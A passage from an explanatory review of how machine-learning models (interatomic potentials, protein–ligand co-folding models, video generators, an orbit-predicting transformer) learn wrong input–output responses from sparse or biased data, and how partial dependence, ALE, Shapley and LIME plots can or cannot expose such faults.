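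This evidence comes mainly from one liquid, and the long-simulation comparison used only one run of each potential. Force errors on the test structures were nearly the same for both methods, so a developer who checked only those errors could easily have missed the problem.

It is not clear how far the newest potentials have overcome softening. In the 2026 study, MACE-MP-0b still underestimated energies by about 16 meV per atom during its own simulation, but it was trained on the same near-equilibrium crystals as MACE-MP-0. Newer datasets such as OMol25, which contains more than 83 million molecules, are much broader, but neither study tested a potential trained on OMol25.

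### Drug molecules that stay in a ruined binding site

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular pocket on a protein, called the binding site. A molecule that attaches this way is a *ligand*. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together, from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms (Å) of their true positions, where 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre. By this standard, AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's co-folding model, was right for about 81% of the complexes in a widely used benchmark, or about 93% when also given the binding site's location.

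Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand*, tested AlphaFold3 and three other models by destroying binding sites. Their main example was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule with a strong negative charge that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold it there. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways:

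- *Removal* replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, so almost nothing in the pocket could hold the ligand by a side chain.
- *Packing* replaced them with phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings should fill the pocket.
- *Inversion* replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity, such as a large one in place of a small one.

They also altered the ligands. In one test, they added methyl groups step by step to glucose in the pocket of another protein, glucose dehydrogenase. Methyl groups take up space and prevent glucose from forming the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. In the other, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with tails carrying a charge of +1, +2 or +3, which the positive pocket should repel.

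| Change | AlphaFold3 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom | Chai-1 | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | ATP stays, placed less precisely | ATP stays | ATP stays, almost unchanged | ATP stays, tail shifts slightly |
| Packing | ATP moves but remains near the pocket | ATP stays inside | ATP stays inside | ATP moves but remains near the pocket |
| Inversion | ATP stays | ATP stays | ATP stays | ATP stays |
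| Methyl groups on glucose | gradually moves out, remains nearby | gradually moves out, remains nearby | leaves at the first methyl group | still close to the site with all groups added |
| Positive tail on ATP | partly leaves at +3 | hardly moves | hardly moves | partly leaves at +3 |

In several of the packing and inversion predictions, atoms of the ligand and the protein overlapped, which is physically impossible. Results were similar for a second protein, MEK1, which was not in the models' training data. Three of the four models still placed its ligand in nearly the original position after every change to the pocket. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had already misplaced the ligand in the unaltered protein.

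Masters and colleagues checked whether the ligands should leave by running physics-based simulations that estimate how often a ligand is in its pocket. Natural CDK2 held ATP 61% of the time. After packing or inversion it never did, and it never held any of the positively charged versions of ATP. After removal it still held ATP 42% of the time, partly because ATP can also attach to the protein's backbone. A model that leaves ATP in place after removal may therefore be right, so the other tests are better evidence of a fault.

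In the simulation by Masters and colleagues, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and binding fell to 6% only when a second was added. Chai-1 responded to the first methyl group and therefore moved the ligand too early, while the other three models moved it too late. Masters and colleagues nevertheless describe Chai-1's immediate response as the expected one.

A larger test of AlphaFold3 alone applied the three pocket changes to 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold3 placed the ligand in its true position in 78% before the changes and still did so in 42% to 52% afterwards. These figures do not measure how many predictions were wrong, because some of the altered proteins may still bind their ligands and the reported simulations cover only CDK2 and glucose dehydrogenase.

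### Why the ligand stays

Masters and colleagues point to the models' input as a possible reason the ligand does not move, regardless of the number of training examples. Most co-folding programs search databases for related protein sequences and known structures before predicting a structure. Changing 11 amino acids out of several hundred hardly affects which related proteins the search finds, so much of the input stays the same.

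Biased sampling may also contribute. The models learn from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally measured structures. When an entry includes a drug-like ligand, the ligand usually bound to the protein, so the data contain few examples of failed binding. This would be selection on the outcome, and more structures from the same archive would not correct it. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, note that pharmaceutical companies hold data on failed binding, but nobody in these studies has trained a model on such data to see whether it responds better.

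The evidence that scarce training data contributes to the fault is mixed. Masters and colleagues found no correlation between the number of training examples and how strongly the predictions responded to the changes they made. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that accuracy on new complexes depends heavily on the training data. They collected 2,600 protein-ligand systems published after the training cutoff of four co-folding models (AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix). They measured each system's similarity to its closest training example by multiplying how well the two pockets match by how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. All four models became more accurate as similarity increased.

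To test whether the less familiar systems were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave the correct protein shapes and pocket locations to a physics-based docking program. It was about equally successful at every level of similarity to the training data. When a close training example existed, copying the ligand's position from it worked almost as well as AlphaFold3 by the 2 Å standard, which suggests that the models reuse training examples. The benchmark on which AlphaFold3 scored about 81% consists largely of such cases, since 87% of its complexes have a similarity above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

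Scarcity seems to explain part of this. Even in unfamiliar pockets, the models did somewhat better on ligands, such as the building blocks of proteins and DNA, for which the training data contained more than 100 very similar ligands. Most drug-like molecules appear in far fewer structures. Yet Boltz-2, which was trained on over 25,000 more database entries than its predecessor Boltz-1, was not noticeably better on unfamiliar systems.

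These results are compatible because Škrinjar and colleagues measured accuracy on real complexes, while Masters and colleagues measured how predictions responded to changes in the complex. More training examples of ATP in similar pockets could make a model more accurate on new pockets of that kind, but also more likely to leave ATP in a pocket that can no longer bind it.

A more recent study, however, found no clear trend between accuracy and similarity to the training data. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets. Half of the predicted ligand positions were off by more than 3.45 Å, and some unfamiliar complexes were predicted accurately while some familiar ones were not.

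Differences in method may account for the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared receptor sequences and ligands separately, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared the ligand's position within the pocket and showed that the simpler measures miss many close matches. The receptors also came only from families missing from the training data, which leaves less variation in similarity. (The lead authors work at Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software that the study recommends for correcting the predictions, but this is no reason to doubt the missing trend in particular.)

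Zhang and colleagues report an error that appears to result from biased data. Some drugs bind away from a receptor's main pocket, but Boltz-1x often placed them in it. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too many examples of binding in the main pocket, although they did not test this by changing the balance of the data.

| Case | Data and score | Wrong response | How researchers found it | Evidence that sparsity or bias caused it |
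|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, Di Natale and colleagues | Three years in one apartment; LSTM error 1.27 °C | Almost no effect of heating or cooling, sometimes the wrong sign | Heated, cooled or left one room alone in the model | Moderate: similar controllers probably hid the effect, but nobody varied the heating independently |
| River flow, Yokoo and colleagues | Twelve training years on one river; efficiency 0.80 | Spring flood without snow; 17–39% of added winter water reaches the river | Removed precipitation, then added it only in winter | Weak: missing combinations are plausible but untested, with one network |
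| Forces between atoms, Deng and colleagues | Up to 1.58 million structures; MACE and CHGNet among potentials with benchmark errors below 0.1 eV per atom | Energies and forces too small | Compared with DFT away from equilibrium | Fairly strong: broader data reduce the softening, but so do larger networks |
| Ligand position, Masters and colleagues | Protein Data Bank; AlphaFold3 correct for about 81% of a benchmark | Ligand stays after changes that should remove it | Altered the pocket or the ligand | Mixed: accuracy depends on similar examples in one benchmark but not in another, and the response to changes does not track their number |

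## Do larger models trained on more data avoid the fault?

The cases so far give mixed evidence on scale. Larger interatomic potentials were less softened, but extra training data did not make Boltz-2 noticeably better than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar complexes. Part of the difficulty is that "scale" can mean more parameters, more examples of the same kind, or wider coverage of the possible inputs. The causes of a wrong response predict different effects for each:

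| Cause | More parameters | More examples of the same kind | Wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases in a region | little help | helps slowly | helps |
| No cases in a region | changes the error unpredictably | no help | helps |
| Model too rigid to fit the sparse region | helps | no help | little help without more flexibility |
| Selection on outcomes | no help | no help | helps if it adds the excluded cases |
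| Unrecorded treatment or automatic control | no help | no help | helps if the treatment or control varies independently |

Collecting more data in the same way helps slowly because few of the new cases fall in the sparse region. Suppose one case in 10,000 falls there and a model needs 100 such cases to get the sign right. A developer would have to collect a million cases in the usual way, but only 100 if they could choose which cases to collect. Even a fairly large dataset may not be enough. A prostate model covered later still had the fault after training on 68,345 cases.

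### Speeds missing from the training videos

Video generators are a useful test of scale because developers train them on very large collections of video. A generator receives one or more frames and produces the frames that follow. Some researchers hope to use generators as *world models*, which predict how a scene will develop so that a robot or a car can plan its actions.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of moving balls. (This is not the Kang whose finding Rocha and colleagues discuss.) In the simplest videos, one ball moves sideways at a constant speed. The model has to generate the rest of the video from the first three frames, which show how fast the ball is moving. The researchers varied the training data from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the models from 22.5 million to 310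 million parameters, and measured the average error in the ball's velocity.

For speeds and sizes inside the training range, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022, and the largest with the most data had an error of 0.012. Measuring the velocity in a perfect video gives an error of 0.010, so there was almost nothing left to improve. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A model of 89.5 million parameters had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, and a model of 456 million parameters did no better.

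In another experiment, the researchers left a middle range of speeds out of the training data. One training set of 200,000 videos contained only balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, in the simulator's units. Nothing pushes the ball, so a ball that starts at a speed between these ranges should keep that speed. But the model tended to draw it moving faster or slower, closer to the speeds in the training videos. A decision tree makes similar predictions in a gap in its training data.

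When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model drew most of the missing speeds correctly. It also improved when they restored some of the middle speeds but kept the total at 200,000 videos, which is close to the direct test of scarcity described earlier. The simulator adds no measurement noise, and no hidden treatment or selection on outcomes can distort the relationship, so the gap is the likely cause of the errors.

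Extra data outside the gap can make the response worse. Kang and colleagues trained one model on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same videos plus mirror images, with balls moving left. Both models drew slow balls badly, but only the second sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn around and move left. The researchers suggest that the second model matched the slow ball to a mirrored video. They conclude that these models imitate similar training cases instead of learning a general rule.

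Models made similar errors when their training data lacked some combinations of features. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, and it kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases. When the training data tied colour to speed instead, the model changed the object's speed to match its colour.

### More kinds of scene

Wider coverage helped much more. In a harder set of simulations, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which fell and collided. This gives 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues trained on up to 60 of them, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept ten for testing. People then judged whether each generated video broke the laws of physics:

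| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so the table does not fully separate the effect of coverage from the effect of quantity. But the model trained on six combinations already drew familiar scenes well, so more videos of those six would probably have changed little. The last two rows show that more parameters also helped once coverage was wide. The held-out score on familiar combinations hardly changed in any of these comparisons.

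### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also have an implausible internal relationship where its data are plentiful. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its R-squared on held-out systems was above 0.9999.

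The researchers then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a sun and a planet is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the model a little further so that it would output the size of the force on each planet in 10,000 solar systems. Next they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe how its outputs depended on the masses and the distance.

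The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). Three of the five did not contain the distance, so doubling the distance would leave the force unchanged when it should fall to a quarter. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

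The exact formulas probably mean little, since a search for a formula will return something odd when fitted to poor predictions. The comparison also puts the transformer at a disadvantage. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration around a much heavier sun, so its orbit contains very little information about that mass. This cannot explain why distance is missing, however, because the transformer's input includes the positions of both the planet and the sun.

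A broader test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the model on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. The model's method of predicting orbits was therefore not organised around the quantities in Newton's law.

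Underspecification explains this fault better than sparse data does. The test systems were not in a sparsely covered part of the training data, and nobody changed the coverage to see whether the force law improved, so these results don't show that sparse data caused the fault. Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately from the geometry of their orbits before Newton explained the force, and a model can likewise predict orbits without representing the force. Since the model's R-squared is already above 0.9999, training it on more orbits of the same kind would do little to correct the force law.

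The researchers found something similar in models trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. The boards these models reconstructed were often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the true board. The models had apparently kept the information they needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest.

### A physical effect learned from very little data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, provide the strongest evidence against general pessimism about video models. They took six generators that other developers had already trained on large video collections, froze the original weights, and trained small additions on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The training rewarded only matching the videos and contained no term for any physical law. Before this training, none of the generators produced a normal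 swing in any of 60 test cases.

The researchers chose the lamp because its motion separates into effects of decreasing size, each of which they could test alone:

- *Resonance.* The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at close to the lamp's natural frequency.
- *The arc.* The lamp hangs from a rigid rod, so it has to rise at both ends of its swing. For a sideways displacement x and a rod attached a distance D above the tracked point, the rise is about x²/(2D).
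- *Slower large swings.* The time for one full swing is about T₀·(1 + θ²/16), where T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing.

Engineers call the third effect softening. It is a real physical effect that a correct model should reproduce, unlike the softening of the interatomic potentials. To test for it, the researchers gave each generator two seconds of a true swing and had it continue the lamp's motion with the ceiling still. A generator passed if its typical result was closer to the true motion than to that of a simplified pendulum without the effect.

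All six generators reproduced the resonance, and five reproduced both the arc and the softening. In the training videos, the squared displacement due to softening was only 0.74% of that due to the swing, and most of it came from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°. Large swings were therefore a sparse region of the training data, but five of the six models still learned the right direction of the response there.

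Copying the two seconds of motion does not explain this. When the researchers replaced that motion with a false swing that had no softening, the generators still produced most of the effect. The generators also responded correctly to changes they had not seen in training. In 63 cases, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through. Wan, the most accurate generator, followed 60 closely, and SANA, the weakest, followed 27.

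Simulated videos contain almost no noise, so the earlier formula for a reversed sign helps explain the success with rare large swings. The earthquakes were also independent of the lamp, unlike heating that responds to the cold. The study is therefore good evidence that sparse data doesn't have to produce a wrong response, but it did not test biased data.

A generator can also pass with a response of the wrong size. Among the five that passed, the typical softening ranged from 0.60 to 1.32 times the true amount.

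### A wrong video need not mean a missing law

Given only a single picture, the same generators could appear to have learned nothing about gravity. Hunyuan, the second most accurate generator, left a lamp pictured at 60° motionless in the air. When it was instead given two seconds of video of a true swing ending in the same position, it made the lamp swing with the correct softening. Only Wan reproduced the softening from a single picture, and only in three of four random seeds.

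Li, Wang and colleagues explain that predicting a lamp's motion requires a law and the lamp's starting state, meaning its position and velocity. A picture shows only the position, and the training videos always began with the lamp at rest in its normal place. A model may therefore have learned how lamps swing but still infer the wrong state from an unfamiliar picture. Its estimate of the state can also become wrong later in a long video, because it generates the video in two-second pieces, each continuing from the last.

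This distinction may also matter for the speeds missing from the training data. Three frames are enough to determine a ball's speed, but a model could estimate an unfamiliar speed incorrectly and then apply the law of inertia correctly to the wrong number. Kang and colleagues did not test whether this happened or the model had learned the wrong law. The predicted motion would be equally wrong in either case, but the two errors need different fixes.

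The lamp study also suggests that earlier training on varied videos helps. Two models trained only on the same lamp videos had about half of Wan's error on validation cases, and given two seconds of motion they also passed the softening test. But they could not keep the lamp's shape when they started from a single picture at a large angle. They also merged three hanging objects into one, because every training video showed only one. All six of the original generators kept the objects separate.

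Wider coverage is a natural explanation, although the pretrained models also had many more parameters in total. Wan, Hunyuan and Helios also generated lamps swinging at roughly the right speeds when the lamps were longer or shorter than any in the training data, by 14% to 17% of the nearest training length. This is evidence against the view that video models only imitate the nearest training case, at least for modest steps outside the data.

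Brief events were harder to learn. A version of Wan trained on several systems learned when a block on a shaking floor would begin to rock, but at each impact the block lost only 31% as much rotational speed as it should have. Giving the model the true recent motion made the video more accurate but did not correct the impacts. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that impacts have less influence on training because they last only a moment, whereas softening acts throughout every swing.

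### How accurate current video models are

These experiments used simple scenes and specially trained models. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight current video generators on 40 tasks, including collisions, reflections, melting ice and magnets. Each generator made four videos per task, and the best generator scored 57.76 out of 100.

Most of the score comes from measurements of the videos. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels before landing, and two pendulums of equal length should keep the same time even if one has a heavier weight. Such ratios do not require knowing the true scale of the scene. A language model that can interpret video first scores each video's consistency, C, out of 100. With P as the score for physics, the total is

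0.15·C + 0.85·P if C is at least 80, and 0.15·C otherwise.

A smooth video with entirely wrong physics can therefore score up to 15, while a video in which the ball briefly disappears may get no credit for correct physics. The total is a fair measure of whether the generators are reliable, but not of how many physical laws they have learned.

Scores have risen on Physics-IQ, an older benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. The similarity between two recordings of the same experiment defines a score of 100%. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 29.5% for the best generator and found that visual realism was unrelated to physical accuracy. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports a score of 45.6 for a specially trained model, using the original scoring formula.

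Some of the score differences on this benchmark come from the test itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear instructions for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. Correcting the benchmark changed the ranking of six generators considerably. On the corrected version, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports scores of 38.4 for a Wan model with 14 billion parameters and 29.2 for one with 5 billion. More detailed instructions raised another model's score from 36.0 to 43.6, nearly as large a difference as the one between the two Wan models.

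Larger models still make physical errors in rare, abrupt events such as car crashes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, reconstructed the cars' speeds from generated videos and checked whether each crash conserved momentum and created no kinetic energy. Both small and large models had notable faults, often in videos that looked realistic. The researchers did not vary the number of crashes in the training data, so it is unclear how much the rarity of crashes contributes to these faults.

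## Can plots and attributions of the model's response expose the fault?

Plots of the pneumonia model's scores are easy to read because the model is additive. In most other models the response to an input varies from case to case, so a plot has to summarise many different responses. A reversed sign is visible in only some of these summaries.

### How to compute the summaries

*Partial dependence* is the average prediction when one input is set to the same value t for every case:

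PD(t) = (1/n)·Σ f(t, rest_i),

where rest_i stands for the other inputs of case i. To compute it, replace the input with t in all n records, leave everything else as recorded and average the predictions. Then repeat this for other values of t.

*Individual response curves* use the same predictions without averaging them. Each case has its own curve, f(t, rest_i) plotted against t, which shows the learned response directly.

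An *average-prediction plot* looks similar, but it averages the predictions for cases whose recorded input is already close to t, without changing any inputs.

*Accumulated local effects*, or ALE, change the input by only a small amount. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, computes them as follows:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals with about the same number of cases in each. Call the edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on.
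2. For each case, predict the outcome with the input at the upper edge of its interval and again at the lower edge, keeping the other inputs as recorded. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The running total is the ALE curve, apart from a constant that centres it on zero.

This takes two predictions per case, while partial dependence at 50 values takes 50.

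*Shapley attributions*, which many people know by the name of the software package SHAP, explain one prediction at a time. They divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. An input's attribution is the average change in v when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the p inputs could be revealed:

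φ_j = Σ_S [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)! / p!]·[v(S and j) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other inputs. With two inputs this is

φ₁ = ½·[v(1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

Plotting φ_j against input j for many cases gives a Shapley curve. There are two common ways to fill in the unknown inputs when computing φ_j. One takes their values from randomly chosen cases, which breaks any link between the known and unknown inputs. The other uses only values that occur together with the known ones, which keeps the link.

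### Two inputs that are always equal

The earlier example of f = 2x₂ − x₁ shows how much the choice of summary matters. This model scores as well as f = x₁ when the inputs are equal in every record. If the data contain the three cases (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), both models predict 0, 1 and 2.

For the model 2x₂ − x₁, setting x₁ to 0 in every case gives predictions of 0, 2 and 4, which average 2. Setting it to 2 gives −2, 0 and 2, which average 0. Partial dependence therefore falls by 1 for each unit of x₁. ALE gives the same slope, since raising x₁ from 1 to 2 for the case (2, 2) lowers the prediction from 3 to 2. But the average-prediction plot rises from 0 to 2, because x₂ rises with x₁.

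The two kinds of Shapley attribution also disagree. Take the case (2, 2), where the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 1. If we break the link, knowing only x₁ = 2 gives an expected prediction of 2·1 − 2 = 0, and knowing only x₂ = 2 gives 2·2 − 1 = 3. Then

φ₁ = ½·(0 − 1) + ½·(2 − 3) = −1.

If we keep the link, either input determines the other, so both expected predictions are 2 and

φ₁ = ½·(2 − 1) + ½·(2 − 2) = ½.

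| Effect of one unit of x₁ | f = x₁ | f = 2x₂ − x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | +1 | −1 |
| Every individual curve | +1 | −1 |
| Accumulated local effects | +1 | −1 |
| Average-prediction plot | +1 | +1 |
| Shapley, link broken | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley, link kept | +½ | +½ |

The average-prediction plot and the Shapley attributions that keep the link are the same for both models because they use only predictions for recorded combinations of inputs, and the models make identical predictions for all of those. A method can find this fault only if it uses predictions for combinations that are absent from the data. ALE does this, but it never moves an input by more than the width of one interval.

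Adding up the attributions of linked inputs avoids the disagreement, since −1 + 2 and ½ + ½ both equal 1. *Application of SHAP values for inferring the optimal functional form of covariates* (Janssen, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2022) does this for a random forest that predicts how quickly patients with haemophilia clear a clotting factor from the blood. The data covered only 119 patients, whose weight, body mass index and age were correlated, so the effect of each could obscure the others. Adding the attributions for body mass index to those for weight hardly changed the weight curve. The sum reasonably describes how the prediction changes when the inputs change together, but it would hide a reversed effect in one of them.

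### When the alarm is false

A negative response to x₁ with x₂ held fixed may describe a change that cannot happen. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from two displays of one thermometer, neither can change without the other. But if x₁ is heating power and x₂ is a function of the outdoor temperature, a building controller can create the combinations missing from the data as soon as it starts running. The plots are the same in both cases, so someone who knows the system has to decide which applies.

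Apley gives an example of how badly partial dependence can mislead. He generated 200 cases in which x₂ was nearly equal to x₁ and the outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂², then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values of x₁ because it included predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, which were absent from the data and which the tree overestimated. The ALE curve was close to the true straight line.

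He then added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The networks' cross-validated R-squared was between 0.965 and 0.975, compared with an average of about 0.972 for a perfect model. ALE was close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Apley treats this as a defect of partial dependence, which is fair if the aim is to recover the true relationship from the data. But each curve was a correct average of its network's predictions. The networks were almost as accurate as possible and still differed widely where they had no data, which is another example of underspecification. This matters to anyone planning to use such a network on new combinations of x₁ and x₂, so it is worth drawing both curves and checking which missing combinations are responsible for any differences.

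Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer a cheap check for this problem. Add up the partial dependence curves of all the inputs to get a rough copy of the model. If the inputs are independent, they prove, this is the best copy that any sum of one-input curves can provide, so rescaling the curves cannot improve it. Any improvement suggests that the inputs are dependent. They tested this on simulated data with eight inputs and measured how much rescaling raised the R-squared between the copy and the model:

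| Correlation between inputs | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59.0% | 38.0% |

With independent inputs, the change was at most 0.4% in either direction for every model type except random forests, where rescaling made the copy 1.5% to 4.1% worse. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that tree models distort the curves less because, away from the data, their predictions stay within the range of values they learned, while smooth models can extrapolate to extreme values. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how these models behave in gaps in the data.

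### Averages that hide a subgroup

Partial dependence and ALE both average over cases, so a reversal in a small group can disappear. Suppose a model has learned that the outcome rises by 1 per unit of an input in 95% of cases and falls by 1 per unit in the other 5%. The partial dependence slope is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which looks normal, so the plot would not reveal the fall even if it were a fault.

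Apley's example f = x₁·x₂ is more extreme. When both inputs average zero, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, although raising x₁ increases f when x₂ is positive and decreases it when x₂ is negative. If the inputs also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the ALE curve is ρ·(x₁² − 1), which falls and then rises when ρ is positive. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because neither shows how the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

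Individual curves do reveal these reversals. In the first example, 5% of the curves fall and the rest rise. With thousands of cases, the falling curves may be hidden under the others, so it helps to start all the curves from the same height, colour them by another input or count how many slope the wrong way.

Shapley attributions also give one value per case, but they are much less sensitive to this fault. Suppose that the input averages zero and is independent of membership in the reversed group, which the model receives as a second input. When the input becomes known first, its effect is the average slope of 0.90. When it becomes known second, its effect for a case in the reversed group is the true slope of −1. The attribution gives each equal weight:

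½ × 0.90 + ½ × (−1) = −0.05 per unit.

A full reversal therefore looks like almost no effect. If a reversed group makes up a share q of the cases, the slope in the Shapley plot is −q, so the fault is hardest to see in the rarest groups. The Shapley method attributes the rest of the reversal to the input that records group membership. Keeping or breaking the link between the inputs makes no difference here because they are independent.

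Averaging does not hide a reversal at extreme values of the plotted input itself. The pneumonia model's predicted risk falls after age 100 for every patient, so the average falls too. The problem is that the model learned this drop from few patients.

### How much data is behind the curve?

Plotting software can draw a curve across any range, even one with no data. A reader could easily take the pneumonia model's flat curve for heart rate as evidence that heart rate does not matter, but small marks along the axis, one for each case, would show the gap in the data behind the curve. To find missing combinations of inputs, the reader would also need a scatter plot of one input against another.

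A *bootstrap band* shows how much the curve depends on which cases happened to be collected. The analyst draws n cases at random from the n available, allowing repeats, then trains a new model on them and calculates its curve. After several hundred repetitions, the band covers the middle 95% of the curves at each input value.

In *Machine Learning for Exposure-Response Analysis*, Harun, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested Shapley curves and bootstrap bands on a simulated two-stage drug trial with 2,000 patients, where they knew the true relationships. A boosted-tree model (XGBoost) had to learn how drug exposure affected the chance of a good outcome, while another factor affected both exposure and outcome.

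After the first stage, the model's AUC on held-out patients was 0.82, close to the best possible value of 0.84. Its Shapley curve for drug exposure followed the true relationship closely. The curve for the other factor had the right shape, an upside-down U, but matched the true relationship poorly at both ends.

Averaging over 500 bootstrap models reduced the errors for this factor, but the 95% bands did not always contain the true effect. For drug exposure in the first stage, the true effect fell outside the band in the second, third and fourth of ten patient groups ordered by exposure. A model that related first-stage exposure to the final outcome had small misses at the extremes. The ends of a curve are therefore especially suspect, but Harun and colleagues' results do not show that the middle is reliable.

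The resampling method also affects the width of the bands. When the researchers repeatedly trained on 90% of the patients, drawn without repeats, the bands were unrealistically narrow. Any two such training sets share at least 80% of all the patients, so the models can't differ much. The researchers also advise calculating Shapley values only for patients outside the training data. Before they tuned the model's settings, it classified its training patients perfectly, and the attributions for those patients were skewed towards their actual outcomes.

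Even a correctly calculated band covers only chance differences between samples, so it can be narrow around a response that is wrong because of biased sampling or the way the model extrapolates.

The plots cannot show why a response has the sign it does, either. Janssen and colleagues' model predicted slower clearance at one of five treatment centres, and they suspected an unrecorded difference between the centres. (Clinicians examine Shapley plots in a case covered later.)

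### Which explanations match the model best?

Selbæk and Hammer also compared explanation methods on 13 real datasets. They added up each method's one-input curves and measured how well the total reproduced the model's predictions on held-out cases. Along with the methods above, they included LIME, which approximates the model near each case with a simple linear formula. The average R-squared was 0.798 for Shapley attributions, 0.713 for ALE, 0.702 for partial dependence and 0.540 for LIME. The difference between ALE and partial dependence could easily be due to chance.

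The Shapley advantage came from dependence between the inputs. In all five simulated designs with independent inputs, Shapley attributions did slightly worse than partial dependence. The researchers also left out one real dataset on which partial dependence had failed very badly for one model, so the published average probably overstates how well partial dependence performed.

However, this score cannot show whether an explanation would expose a reversed sign. In the three-case example, breaking the link between x₁ and x₂ gives attributions of −(x₁ − 1) and 2(x₂ − 1), and keeping it gives ½(x₁ − 1) and ½(x₂ − 1). The two pairs disagree about the sign of x₁'s effect, but both would get a perfect score because each adds up to the model's prediction minus its average in every recorded case. It is therefore not very reassuring that two versions of Shapley attribution for tree models, one for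 each way of filling in unknown inputs, differed by only 0.0004 in R-squared. They could still have disagreed about individual inputs.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when inputs are highly correlated, measures of overall importance that break the correlation often give drastically different results from those that keep it, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings. An importance score usually has no sign, so it cannot show that the model has reversed the direction of an input's effect.

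Other ways of grading explanations can do worse than chance. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by shuffling the values along each curve, which destroys its shape and can turn a rise into a fall. Infidelity, a popular measure, rated the original above the shuffled version only 35% of the time. Measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs did so only 28% and 29% of the time.

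The software can also introduce a wrong sign. For models that predict quantities, the standard LIME program stores its coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another, so reading the wrong label reverses every effect. Selbæk and Hammer caught this mistake during development and now guard against it by running LIME on a model that is known to increase with one input. Anyone who finds a surprising reversal could run the same test before attributing it to the model.

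### Cues that nobody suspects

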